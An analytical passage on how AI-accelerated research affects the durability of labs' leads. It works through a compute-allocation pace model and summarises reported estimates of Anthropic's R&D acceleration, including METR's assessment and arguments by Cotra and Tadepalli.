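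If computers keep improving in the meantime, the lead shrinks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models the pace of research as

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of current models, and φ(F) is how productive they are at research. K is total computing, x is the share used for research, and ε is 0.5 in the main example. Total computing doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. At full speed, a lab takes 18 months to get from automating coding to outperforming top experts.

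This equation can be used to compare a world that starts those 18 months on time with one that starts six months late but has the same computers at every date. The late world finishes at month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(6/12) − 1

T is 20.4 months, so a six-month delay at the start shrinks to 2.4 months by the end, and k is 0.4. The function φ drops out, so the answer doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. But if the late world's computers also arrive six months late, because nobody was earning money from AI to pay for them, the full six-month delay remains. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether the early start also brought the computers forward.

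One lab's lead over another works differently, because the two can speed up by different amounts. The gap widens if only the leader's pace doubles. If every lab's pace doubles, a three-point gap on Epoch's index takes one month to close instead of two.

The evidence on this is mixed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Anthropic and OpenAI were also tied on Epoch's index in October 2026, after a year in which Anthropic had supposedly doubled its pace. Either OpenAI had sped up too, or Anthropic had started the year behind, or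 Anthropic's best models were still unreleased.

A lab that keeps its methods secret may keep more of its lead and help its rivals less. When OpenAI published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper in 2020, it gave rivals much of what they needed to catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

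How long a lead lasts also depends on whether it comes from better models or from more computers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues for the importance of better models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that progress depends on computing for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour, so AI must make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra roughly estimates that they would need to be ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported. A rival with weaker models couldn't match that just by hiring more people.

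*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives more weight to computing power. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so tripling the computing for experiments speeds up progress by 64% even if the researchers get no faster. Allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. If that is right, a wealthy latecomer can make up much of an early lead by buying chips, and the number of chips a lab can afford in 2026 matters more than its start in 2021.
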